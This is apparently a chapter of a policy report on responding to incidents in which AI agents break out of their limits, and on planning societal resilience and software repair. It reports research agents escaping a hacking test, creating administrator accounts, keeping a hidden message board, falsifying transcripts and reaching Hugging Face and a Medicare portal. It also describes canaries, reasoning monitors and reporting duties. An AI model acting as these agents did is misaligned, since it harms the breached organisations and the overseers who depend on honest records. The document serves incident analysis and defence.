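For the *detect* stage, the agencies recommend defining each agent's boundary and monitoring the model, the software around it, the machine and the network. They also suggest *canaries*, which are decoys, such as a file or password, that no agent has a legitimate reason to touch. Any use of one raises an alarm. A canary outside the test environment could have revealed the escape without anyone interpreting an agent's intentions.

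OpenAI's monitoring did not directly detect the attack on Hugging Face. The alert on 19 July concerned separate activity against OpenAI's own systems, and investigators found the connection while looking into that activity. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, the company might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face. OpenAI has since used monitors of written reasoning to trace how the behaviour developed, but it improved those monitors using knowledge of what had happened, so their success in hindsight is weak evidence that they would have raised the alarm in July.

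### Shutting down and starting again

In the *respond* stage, an operator has to stop the activity without destroying the evidence. The agencies recommend keeping the model's weights, its environment, and time-stamped logs that nobody can alter, including logs of actions the system refused. An agent's own record may not be enough, since METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, although only on a small scale. The agencies therefore want people to verify the key facts and models from a different family to cross-check the analysis. METR had over a thousand very long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

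OpenAI's shutdown lasted from 20 to 29 July. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled the storage the agents had used for messages. The company also stopped ExploitGym and cut its research environment's outside connections. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of research models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version that it had overlooked, which suggests that it had no complete list of what was running.

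The agencies also tell operators to check whether similar agents are involved, and the events of 19 July show why. Agents based on a different model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping the earlier agents would not have prevented this, because the later ones did not need to communicate with them.

The *recover* stage covers the decision that most clearly went wrong, which was OpenAI's restart of its hacking tests on 7 July, two days after it took the compromised service offline. OpenAI had closed the route it knew about, but the agents found another the next day. The agencies recommend rebuilding from verified copies, confirming that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work, and replaying the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. A replay in early July would probably have been reassuring, because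 the known route was closed. Finding the route the agents used next would have required a search for new ones, by people or by AI systems working where they could do no harm.

An incident during training can also change the system itself, a difficulty that ordinary computer security does not have. Some of the agents that rebuilt the message board on 8 July used a model trained while the first board was running. OpenAI later found that unauthorised communication had increased over a training run that contributed to this model. Wiping the board removed the messages but not whatever the model had learned from using it.

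The agencies call their approach *training-safe recovery*, which means repairing the damage without reinforcing the behaviour or making it harder to detect next time. A developer might return to a version of the model from before the incident and correct the tasks that rewarded the behaviour. This discards the computing work done since that version, so developers who planned to do it will find it harder to follow through near a deadline.

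After the attack, OpenAI removed the internal service from its research environment. It also isolated its tests more strictly, restricted access to model weights, spent more on monitoring models' reasoning and began to centralise its incident response. These changes address the known failures, but another research model still reached the internet in September.

METR wants outsiders to routinely investigate the causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, they would determine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether the developer's fixes address the cause. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and proposes narrower early investigations to establish the basic facts. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that US Senator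 Edward Markey introduced a bill in September to create a five-member board that would investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI. The board would have no regulatory powers. METR depended on an invitation, but the board would not need one if it could demand records.

### Eighty-four days before Australia heard

The *report* stage runs alongside the others. The agencies want operators to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those whose systems it used only to reach another target, and to share timelines and transcripts with them.

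OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. OpenAI made the connection nine days later, on 20 July, and told Hugging Face the same day. The contact also helped OpenAI's own investigation, because Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI had found and that a server name belonging to OpenAI appeared in Hugging Face's evidence.

OpenAI took far longer to report the Australian case. On 18 June 2026, its agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme run by the government agency Services Australia. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later.

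The 84 days include the time before someone at OpenAI had good reason to believe the access had happened and the time the company then took to tell Australia. The total does not show how long each period lasted. OpenAI reviewed old records extensively after 20 July. If one of those reviews uncovered the access, discovery took at least 32 days and notification took at most 52. If OpenAI found out only in September, it was unaware of the access for almost the whole delay.

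If a company takes a long time to discover the access, it needs better monitoring. A reporting deadline would not shorten that delay, because a company cannot report what it does not know. If the company is slow to report the access after discovering it, it needs a deadline and someone with the authority to decide to report. An investigator should therefore ask OpenAI when an employee first saw evidence of the access and when the company confirmed it. If a company counts only from confirmation, its report can seem prompt even when its investigation was slow.

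Other developers have been slow too. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that a false tip an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and that Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies in May. Google's delay may have been largely in confirming the breaches rather than discovering them, and a company can shorten that kind of delay by warning people before it is certain.

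A developer may have good reasons to wait a little before warning anyone. It may have to work out whose system its agent reached and find someone there who will take the message seriously, and a mistaken warning could send an agency looking for an intrusion that never happened. But a short first notice could give the date and the system, say that the details are unconfirmed and ask the recipient to keep its logs. Many organisations delete logs after 90 days. When OpenAI called, an organisation with that policy would have had six days left to save its records of 18 June.

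### What the law requires developers to report

A NIST workshop presentation, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguishes information sharing, a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments, from incident reporting, a formal notice to a designated authority about a qualifying event. Three laws that require AI developers to report incidents differ mainly in their deadlines.

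| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | AI Act, enforceable for general-purpose models since August 2026 |
| What counts | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by its model | Largely the same events as in California | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment |
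| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers of similarly large models | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models |
| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| How soon | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay" |

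A voluntary code of practice defines the EU's phrase more precisely. A developer that follows it makes a first report within 2 days if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for most other serious harm.

New York's reporting deadline is a fifth as long as California's, but neither helps much if an incident falls outside the legal definition, as the attack on Hugging Face might. Nobody died, and California defines a catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The remaining possibility is the deception category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Agents that falsified their transcripts during a hacking test might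 qualify, but a company's lawyers could reasonably argue otherwise. In the EU, the duty to report is clearest for models already on the market, but an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack.

The access to the Medicare portal would be even harder to fit into these categories unless it caused serious harm. Yet both events meet the agencies' definition of a control incident, which depends on whether an agent breached its limits, not on how much damage followed. The agencies ask developers to share such incidents and near misses voluntarily with NIST and NSA. A law that used the same definition would give governments earlier warning, but it would also produce many more reports, some trivial, so it would need the severity scale that the agencies have not yet written.

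These three duties are owed to public authorities. They do not require a developer to notify an organisation harmed by its agent, though privacy law or a contract may. Even if the access to the Medicare portal had triggered all three duties, OpenAI could have met them without contacting Services Australia. A separate duty to warn the affected organisation would close this gap with little added burden. The deadline could be 72 hours after the developer reasonably believes that an agent reached the organisation's systems.

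### What organisations harmed by someone else's agent can do

The main objection to the US guidance, made in TechRadar's article, is that the guidance addresses developers and gives the organisations harmed by their agents almost nothing to do. The article's author, co-founder and chief operating officer of the security vendor Mitiga, counts roughly 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, and says about half reached an outside party. None of the outside parties he lists was training or testing an agent when it was hit. He estimates the true total at more than 80, but this is his own tally and nobody has checked it.

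He also objects that the definition leaves out agents hijacked by an adversary, and that the monitoring recommendations omit the accounts and access tokens an agent uses to act inside a customer's systems.

The author has a commercial interest in persuading companies that they need more protection, but anyone can check his main point against the guidance. The agencies say that the practices "may also apply" to organisations that deploy agents, but offer nothing comparable for bystanders. His objection goes slightly too far, since the guidance protects bystanders indirectly by telling developers to notify them and open a channel for their reports. The guidance also leaves out hijacked agents, but this is less serious than it sounds because existing guidance on cyberattacks covers them. Still, bystanders cannot make a developer follow voluntary guidance, and they may need to act before the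 developer knows about the problem. Hugging Face had cut off the agents a week before OpenAI recognised them as its own.

Much of what such an organisation can do is ordinary security work. It can keep the logs of its important systems for a year instead of 90 days, though this takes more storage and may mean holding personal data for longer. It can publish an address for security reports and make sure someone checks it at weekends. If it uses agents, it can give each one its own credentials, so that it can cancel one agent's access without locking out the staff.

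A company that buys an AI service can ask for contract clauses on notification, audit rights and the preservation of evidence, as participants in a NIST workshop recommended. Such clauses help only the parties to the contract. They would have helped Services Australia only if it had a contract with OpenAI, and bystanders often have no contract with the developer whose agent reaches them. This is the best reason to put the duty to notify into law.

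The security training organisation SANS asks whether a company's incident plan covers a breach caused by a supplier's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what the company owes its own customers. When a developer calls, the organisation can ask for:

- the times of the first and last known access, with the time zone;
- every account, password or key that the agent used or saw;
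- what it read, changed or copied, and where any copies are now;
- whether other agents received the same information;
- the relevant transcripts, and the name of someone who can explain them.

At Hugging Face, agents shared credentials, so stopping the agent that found a password did not stop the others from using it. An affected organisation should replace every exposed credential itself and search for anything the agent left behind, such as a new user account, since the developer can cancel only the credentials it controls. It should treat the developer's account of the incident as a lead and check it against its own logs. SANS also asks whether a company could still analyse malicious files if its AI provider refused to process them during an incident.

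The victim of an AI agent's intrusion may have to report it. Under CIRCIA, a 2022 US law, operators of critical infrastructure will have to tell CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a qualifying cyber incident has occurred. Mondaq's *What CIRCIA Means For The Nation's Critical Infrastructure* put the number of organisations the law might cover at about 316,000. When the article was written, CISA was aiming to issue the final rule in September 2026, and the reporting duties might start late that year or early in 2027. An American hospital may therefore face a firm deadline for reporting an agent's intrusion while the agent's developer is still disputing whether it has anything to report.

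### NIST's plans to revise its general guidance

NIST's guide to incident response, SP 800-61, is meant for any organisation, so a revision could reach the bystanders that the October practices mostly leave out. NIST (2025) last revised the guide in April 2025, before the agent incidents of 2026. In May 2026 NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants, and has since published the findings and its plans as Internal Report 8621.

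The participants described several ways the usual methods fall short. Responders to an ordinary break-in often isolate the affected machine, but this may not stop an agent that has access to many services. Investigators also like to reproduce an incident, but an AI system may behave differently the second time. Technical records may belong to a model provider, a cloud company or a reseller, each of which has only some of the information. Detailed records of prompts and outputs help investigators, but they may contain the personal information that the organisation is trying to protect.

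NIST plans to add AI to the guide. MeriTalk reports that the agency is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that cause harm. Part B matters more for control incidents because an agent can do damage through a technically secure system, as in the wholesaler's case, where nobody broke into the accounts before the invoices disappeared.

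NIST also plans to look at its guidance on logs and information sharing, and to set up a group where companies, researchers and public bodies can compare experience and run exercises. It has set no deadlines for this work. Hospitals, banks and public agencies can ask to join the group now, and they have good reason to. The October guidance drew on feedback from an industry consortium's task group on agents, but the organisations that agents have harmed know best what a useful warning would have contained.

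## Planning what society must be able to withstand

When an AI agent breaks into a hospital's systems, the hospital can use only the backups, logs and trained staff it already has. Planners have to decide well beforehand, on a limited budget, which harms to prepare for. This is harder for AI than for floods, because they don't know which AI capabilities will exist when their preparations are finished, or who will have them.

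*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces harm through five steps: a developer builds a capability, the capability spreads to users, somebody uses it dangerously, that use does some initial harm, and the initial harm has wider effects. *Capability-modifying* measures act on the first two steps by changing which capabilities exist or who can get them. Examples are training a model to refuse requests and releasing it in stages. *Adaptation* means changes outside the AI system that reduce the harm done by a given capability once it has spread.

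Adaptation can act at any of the three later steps. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, hoping that an employee will give away a password.

- *Avoidance* makes the dangerous use harder or less attractive. The manufacturer can keep its staff's names and contact details off the internet, and the state can make punishment likely.
- *Defence* makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The manufacturer can train staff to recognise such emails and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files.
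- *Remedy* reduces the damage after the criminal gets in. The manufacturer can keep false designs on its servers, so that whoever buys the stolen files cannot rely on them.

Bernardi and colleagues expect capability-modifying measures to become less effective as training gets cheaper. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. A rule that applies above a fixed level of capability therefore has to cover more and more developers, perhaps eventually including individuals. Restrictions also affect legitimate users, such as a medical student whose model refuses to discuss virology.

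Adaptation has worked for other technologies. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an introduction to the framework by one of its developers, points out that road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Speed limits and safety campaigns contributed, as did seatbelts and airbags. Because seatbelts and airbags are changes to the car itself, the example also supports making the product safer.

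### When AI systems make the decisions

One example in the framework is a gradual loss of control in which nobody intends harm. AI systems seem cheaper than human decision-makers and better on average, so companies, governments and armies give them the work of managers, policymakers and commanders. As the systems' work becomes harder for people to check, institutions bring in AI auditors, which makes the institutions even more dependent on AI. The initial harm is that AI systems make high-stakes decisions on a large scale without effective human oversight. The wider effects might include unjust decisions, military escalation and, at worst, a permanent loss of control.

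A government could ban automated decisions in certain industries or public roles until the systems have proved trustworthy, much as it requires trials of new medicines. Choosing the roles is the difficult part. For example, a health ministry might let an AI system order bandages but not decide who gets an intensive-care bed.

Defence measures are meant to keep people in charge when institutions use AI for important decisions. The law can require a person to make certain decisions, as a 2023 US bill proposed for launching nuclear weapons. Institutions can audit an AI system's decisions before acting on them, and protect employees who report problems. Human approval offers little protection, however, if approvers tire and stop checking decisions carefully. Bernardi and colleagues also count as defence research on making AI systems do what people want even when people cannot supervise them.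 This is alignment work, which suggests that the line between changing AI and adapting to it is less clear than the framework implies.

A public agency could remove a harmful AI system from a critical role, much as competition authorities act against companies that harm consumers. Shared incident reports could reveal a pattern of bad decisions that no single institution would notice. The agency also needs staff who can judge a system's decisions without asking another AI system. Once a system is removed, as with a kill switch, someone must be able to do the work without it. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, recommends that infrastructure operators preserve manual ways of working despite the cost of maintaining them. For the health ministry, this would mean keeping enough doctors who regularly allocate beds themselves.

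Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as illustrations and do not claim they would work. In this example, avoidance matters most because defence and remedy both become harder the longer an institution relies on AI.

### From identifying a risk to acting on it

A planner cannot draw up such a list once and leave it, since new models change the threats. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle of three steps:

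1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks from AI.
2. Identify possible adaptations and compare them.
3. Put the best ones into effect and measure whether they work, then start again.

They define resilience as society's capacity to carry out this cycle. That is narrower than the usual meaning, which also includes absorbing harm and recovering from it.

For the first step, planners can use reports of large training runs to learn about a capability before training, and tests to learn about it before release. Later they can see where organisations use the system and what goes wrong. The second step may require inventing something new, as happened with airbags.

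The third step is often the slowest. Governments took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its harms. AI-generated child sexual abuse material is already a similar case. Casper and Mindermann consider the science of preventing it comparatively mature, but prevention lags because companies have not agreed on standards or adopted the available methods, and because users can strip safeguards out of models.

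### Finding the weak points

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon et al., 2025) proposes a way to find where a country is weak by assessing three things. *Vulnerability* covers background conditions that make a society more susceptible to harm. *Coping capacity* is what the society can use to respond and recover immediately after a shock. *Adaptive capacity* covers policies that reduce the risk over the longer term. Planners look for measurable indicators of each.

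| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on digital services; number and severity of attacks | Hospital beds; population health and density; access to weapons materials and expertise |
| Coping capacity | Incident response; number of security professionals; how widely organisations install updates | Emergency plans; stockpiles of medicines; trained responders |
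| Adaptive capacity | Training of future specialists; security standards for critical infrastructure | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA; long-term health planning |

Gandhi and colleagues tried this on Australia with public data. They found that only 15 per cent of government bodies met the required cybersecurity practices in 2024, although an international index placed the country in its top tier that year. Australia had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Australia also did not require sellers to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Planners can act on each of these findings, but they would have missed the first if they had relied on the index.

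Gandhi and colleagues call their Australian trial preliminary, and it did not validate the framework. They gave Australia no overall score because they had no baseline for how much capacity is enough. Some of the evidence is also weak. The trial uses the number of software developers on the website GitHub as a proxy for the number of security professionals, and the B minus for Australia's plan for chemical and biological incidents appears to be a grade from the AI model Claude.

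Validating the framework would require showing that places with better results suffer less from the same shock. One possible test case is the July 2024 outage, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted banks, airlines and police in Australia and cost the country more than A$1 billion. Gandhi and colleagues mention this as a sign of Australia's dependence on foreign technology, yet none of their indicators measures how many services rely on a single supplier. They also leave out loss of control, because the concepts needed to measure a society's capacity to deal with it are still underdeveloped.

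The framework is therefore useful as a checklist but not yet as a score. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that a developer might give a model's hacking capabilities lower priority in a country with strong cyber defences. This would be unwise even with a validated score, because someone who gets the model in a well-defended country can use it to attack a poorly defended one.

### How long the adaptation window is

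The *adaptation window* is the time between a capability's first appearance at a leading developer and its wide availability. Planners usually estimate it from how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Estimates differ, partly because they measure different things.

| Source | Lag of open-weight models | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Casper and Mindermann | 3 to 12 months | Common benchmarks, varying by capability |
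| AISI, earlier trends report | 4 to 8 months | General capability, from external data |
| AISI, cyber evaluation | 4 to 7 months | Cyber capability of two recent models |

The figure in the second row comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The figure in the third row is the most relevant to planners concerned with hacking. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The lag was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that the open-weight models are much cheaper to run.

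Open-weight models' lag behind the leading US models may not keep shrinking. AISI and its US counterpart later tested Kimi K3, which set a new record among open-weight models for offensive cyber tasks. It was still far behind the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Its safeguards did not block the development or use of attacks.

These lags only approximate the adaptation window. AISI counts from the closed model's release, but the developer has the capability earlier, which makes the window longer. The period without attacks may be shorter than the window, because a criminal may get around a closed model's safeguards or steal its weights. Wide availability is also a matter of degree, since a model that anyone can download may still need expensive hardware.

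The term *adaptation buffer* seems to come from Helen Toner's 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Helen Toner* also credits her with the concept. But the idea is older. In 2024, Bernardi and colleagues recommended staged release to give society time to adapt, and suggested that defenders could use the best models while widely available ones lagged behind. They cited a 2023 paper for the lag.

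Toner explains more clearly why the time is limited. The cost of building the best model keeps rising, but the cost of reproducing any fixed level of capability falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming computer in a couple of years. She concludes that governments cannot indefinitely keep a dangerous capability from spreading without increasingly invasive controls, and should use the delay to prepare. Her buffer can start before the adaptation window does, as soon as people can clearly foresee a capability, so better forecasts lengthen it. Limited delays to open release also lengthen it.

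### A repair programme that takes 180 days

Suppose a new closed model can find flaws in the software that runs a country's hospitals, and defenders start using it on the day of its release. They need 180 days in total, with 30 to find the flaws and sort them by severity, 60 to repair them and 90 to install the repairs in every hospital. The table is based on 30-day months and the assumption that attackers get the capability when an open-weight model catches up.

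| Lag of open-weight models | Defenders start at release | Defenders start 30 days earlier | Defenders start 60 days earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 90 days exposed | 60 days exposed | 30 days exposed |
| 4 months | 60 days exposed | 30 days exposed | None |
| 7 months | None, 30 days to spare | None, 60 days to spare | None, 90 days to spare |

AISI's range of 4 to 7 months therefore allows for anything from two months of danger to none. A planner who used the midpoint, 5.5 months, would expect 15 days of danger and might decide that was tolerable. Planning for 4 months is safer, because finishing early does little harm compared with finishing late.

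Early access helps more than the table shows. If hospitals install the repairs at a steady rate, a third of them are safe when a four-month window closes. The rest become safe over the next 60 days, and their total exposure is equivalent to leaving every hospital unprotected for 20 days. If defenders start 30 days earlier, only a third of the hospitals are still exposed when the window closes, and these become safe over the next 30 days. Total exposure falls by three quarters, to the equivalent of 5 days. In practice, the last hospitals to install a repair are often those with the fewest technical staff, so some would stay exposed for much longer.

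Delaying the open-weight model by 30 days would have the same effect in this example, but the closed model's developer cannot arrange that alone. Installing the repairs in 30 days instead of 90 would close the four-month gap completely. It might also be the best investment, since fast installation would help against every later model.

Early access also has drawbacks. Each additional organisation with the model is another place where someone could steal or misuse it. A developer is also likely to start with large technology companies that can use the model well, while a small hospital may need someone to do the work for it.

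### Why governments neglect resilience

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give a political explanation in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Resilience requires a legislature to approve funding, several agencies to cooperate, and large numbers of schools, hospitals and utilities to change how they work. In their view, the US federal government does this badly because decades of added procedures and veto points have weakened it. Restricting a few AI companies is easier, since the president can sometimes do so without new legislation. Such restrictions also feel fairer, because the burden falls on the companies that create the risk.

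Resilience is harder to fund because it imposes no costs on AI companies, although this has been counted in its favour. If the companies do not pay for the hospitals' repairs, taxpayers and patients will.

There is also an economic reason. Jackson recalls that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, researchers worried that businesses would hesitate to protect themselves because harm could still reach them through a less protected partner. AI creates the same *weakest-link problem*. If a hospital secures its own network but its laboratory supplier does not, the hospital may still have to cancel operations. Others that paid nothing also get some of the benefit of the hospital's spending. Jackson suggests that businesses work together, or that regional or national governments take the lead.

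Jackson also finds that the main AI strategies of the United States, China and the European Union all include measures against risk but do not treat resilience as a source of national advantage. China has fewer of the veto points that Kapoor and Narayanan describe, so veto points cannot fully explain this omission. Jackson attributes it to governments seeing AI as a sprint, in which any effort on safety looks like a delay.

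None of the three gives figures for what governments spend on resilience to AI or what they would need to spend, so the claim that it is underfunded remains a judgement. Climate policy has better numbers, and Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that 27 per cent of climate finance goes to adaptation. A comparable figure for AI would show a legislature how much of its spending on AI risk goes to resilience, although it would not show what the right share is.

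To persuade governments, Jackson argues that the benefit that counts is the one left after subtracting the harm from accidents and misuse. Suppose AI brings each of two countries benefits worth 100 a year. The first suffers harm worth 98 a year. The second is better prepared and suffers 5 per cent less, or 93.1. The first country's net benefit is therefore 2 a year and the second's is 6.9. Even if the first starts five years earlier, the second overtakes it in total net benefit within just over two years of starting.

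The result depends heavily on how harmful AI is. If the harm costs the first country only 20 a year, better preparation saves the second just 1 a year, so it needs 400 years to catch up. Jackson's own illustration uses costs close to the benefits, and he accepts that resilience matters less for competition when the costs are small. A finance ministry may be more convinced by his argument that many of the preparations are useful anyway. Better defences against disease, for example, help in a natural outbreak even if nobody uses AI to cause an outbreak.

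### Harms that leave no time to adapt

Kapoor and Narayanan rely on examples of harms from which society recovered. Early internet worms did billions of dollars in damage, and for a time teenagers could bring down the largest shopping sites. Companies responded with rewards for people who reported flaws, automated testing and faster repairs, without restricting access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that this transition was painful and expect the transition to AI to be difficult too. But society can learn from its mistakes this way only if it survives the first ones.

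Some harms happen too fast for anyone to respond. OpenAI's agents took less than a day to spread through Hugging Face's systems. No emergency budget could have helped in that time, but a backup stored off the network is available at any time. The speed of AI attacks is therefore a reason to spend earlier, and on measures that don't need someone to make a decision during the attack.

Harm too large to recover from is a more serious problem for the case for resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that someone who wants to cause a pandemic still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that society can stop them at those points whatever an AI model tells them. This is a good argument for prevention outside the AI system, but it offers little help once a disease is spreading, because deaths cannot be reversed. Jackson writes that a country would then have to get through the early phase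 before other responses were available, and that COVID-19 showed how hard such resilience is to build. He excludes human extinction from his scenarios.

Toner acknowledges limits to her proposal. She doubts society would cope if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. She also does not apply the proposal to AI systems that escape human control, because people have never had to adapt to machines more capable than themselves, though they have long experience with dangerous tools.

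For harms of this kind, a planner has to rely more on limiting the capability itself. Kapoor and Narayanan object that such limits gain a few months at most and that one breakthrough in cheap training could undo them. That is a strong objection to a permanent ban, but in the hospital example two months reduced exposure from 60 days to none. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that tests before release could give defenders more time, and Toner supports limited delays for the same reason. Any such delay should come with a list of the repairs to finish before it ends and who is paying for each.

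## Strengthening software, infrastructure, biosecurity and public information

A list of repairs to finish before a delay ends would usually start with software, since nearly every hospital, bank and water company depends on it. It would also cover the physical services that software runs, defences against a deliberate epidemic, and the ways people judge whether to believe what they see and read. Specialists in these fields mostly know what needs doing, but each field faces a different obstacle.

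### More flaws than anyone can repair

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that lets an intruder do something the owner did not intend, such as read patients' records or shut down a pump. Defenders deal with a flaw in five steps:

1. They find it, ideally before an attacker does.
2. They check that it is real and judge how serious it is.
3. They report it privately to whoever maintains the software.
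4. The maintainer writes and tests a repair, called a patch.
5. Everyone who uses the software installs the patch.

By convention, whoever finds a software flaw keeps it secret for 90 days or, if a patch comes out within that time, until about 45 days after the patch. AI has sped up finding flaws far more than the steps that follow.

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in April 2026, gave about 50 organisations a head start through early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company considered too dangerous for general release. Many of these organisations build or maintain software that much of the internet depends on. Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits, and its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join.

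According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, most of the partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software within a month, and together they had found more than 10,000. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic chose these examples to illustrate its own product, so they are probably among the better ones.

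Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 *open-source* projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Companies build such code into their products, but volunteers often maintain it. Defenders gained much less from the head start here. By 22 May the model had flagged 6,202 flaws that it rated serious. Anthropic and outside security firms had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 as real and 1,094 as serious. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had repaired 75.

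Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number: much of the 90-day period remained, some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it, and many had more work than they could handle. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down. The first reason no longer applies to the flaws reported by May. In September, Garrity analysed Anthropic's public ledger for the security company VulnCheck in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). VulnCheck updated the count in November in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

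| Anthropic's ledger | 8 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings in total | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Findings made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | About 1,654 |

In two months Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 repairs. By 22 May it had reported at least 1,129 flaws of all severities to maintainers. The September ledger lists 202 repairs. Even if all of these were for flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers had visibly repaired fewer than one in five of those flaws after more than 90 days.

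The ledger is a poor measure of the whole project, though. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Glasswing has led to only 217 repairs, but Mozilla alone made more than that in one version of Firefox. The ledger appears to cover the open-source scans and omit partners' repairs to their own code. In September, Garrity also counted only about 2,100 findings marked as reported to a maintainer, so the low ratio of repairs to findings (217 to 37,966) doesn't mean that maintainers ignore over 99 per cent of the reports they receive.

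In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that Anthropic wants people to trust results whose details it will not release, and he denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. About a fifth of the findings have since become public in the ledger. Anthropic itself says that generally available models can find many flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. If Schneier is right about the models, restricting Mythos gave defenders less time than Anthropic hoped, because attackers could already use models about as good.

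### Who writes the patches

At first, maintainers complained that AI-generated security reports were bad. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used file-transfer project curl, stopped paying rewards for reports in January 2026 because so many were worthless. The reports improved in the spring, but then there were too many of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that the security inbox of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, went from about nine messages a month to about 70. If each takes an hour to assess, that is nearly nine working days a month before any repairs. Many reports are also duplicates. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called its private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools were reporting the same flaws.

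Report quality is also still a problem. VulnCheck notes that one of Anthropic's scanning tools leaves maintainers to check whether its findings are real, and that the curl project rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

Few people are available to do this work. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a list of 23 critical open-source projects, 11 of which have only one or two maintainers. The maintainer of libxml2, which many applications use to read data files, stepped down in September 2025 after years of work for little pay.

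Repairs have kept up better where the organisation that finds the flaws also owns the code. Companies using a generally available Claude model patched over 2,100 flaws in their own software in three weeks, according to Anthropic. People who find flaws in somebody else's code could therefore send a tested repair with the report. Higgins's *Open-source maintainers have thankless—but essential—jobs* quotes an Amazon engineer who recommends this but finds it tricky to get the repair accepted, because open source depends on trust. Maintainers are right to be careful with code from strangers, because the attacker who compromised the xz compression library in 2024 had first spent years doing useful work for the project.

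A clearing house could at least merge duplicate reports of a flaw before they reach a maintainer. The US government announced one in July as part of the Gold Eagle programme, and industry announced at least five initiatives of its own within about two months. The number of initiatives is little evidence of their effect, so a funder could ask each one how many flaws it has helped to repair and how many machines now have the patch.

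### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

Attackers may have the advantage because they need only one flaw that defenders have missed. They can also learn from a patch where the flaw was, and use AI to work out how to exploit it before slower users have installed the patch. Defenders may not understand what the AI did. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026), Rob Karas of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said his team asked an AI system to attack a web application, and it managed to run its own commands remotely. Three testers with 60 years of combined experience could not work out how.

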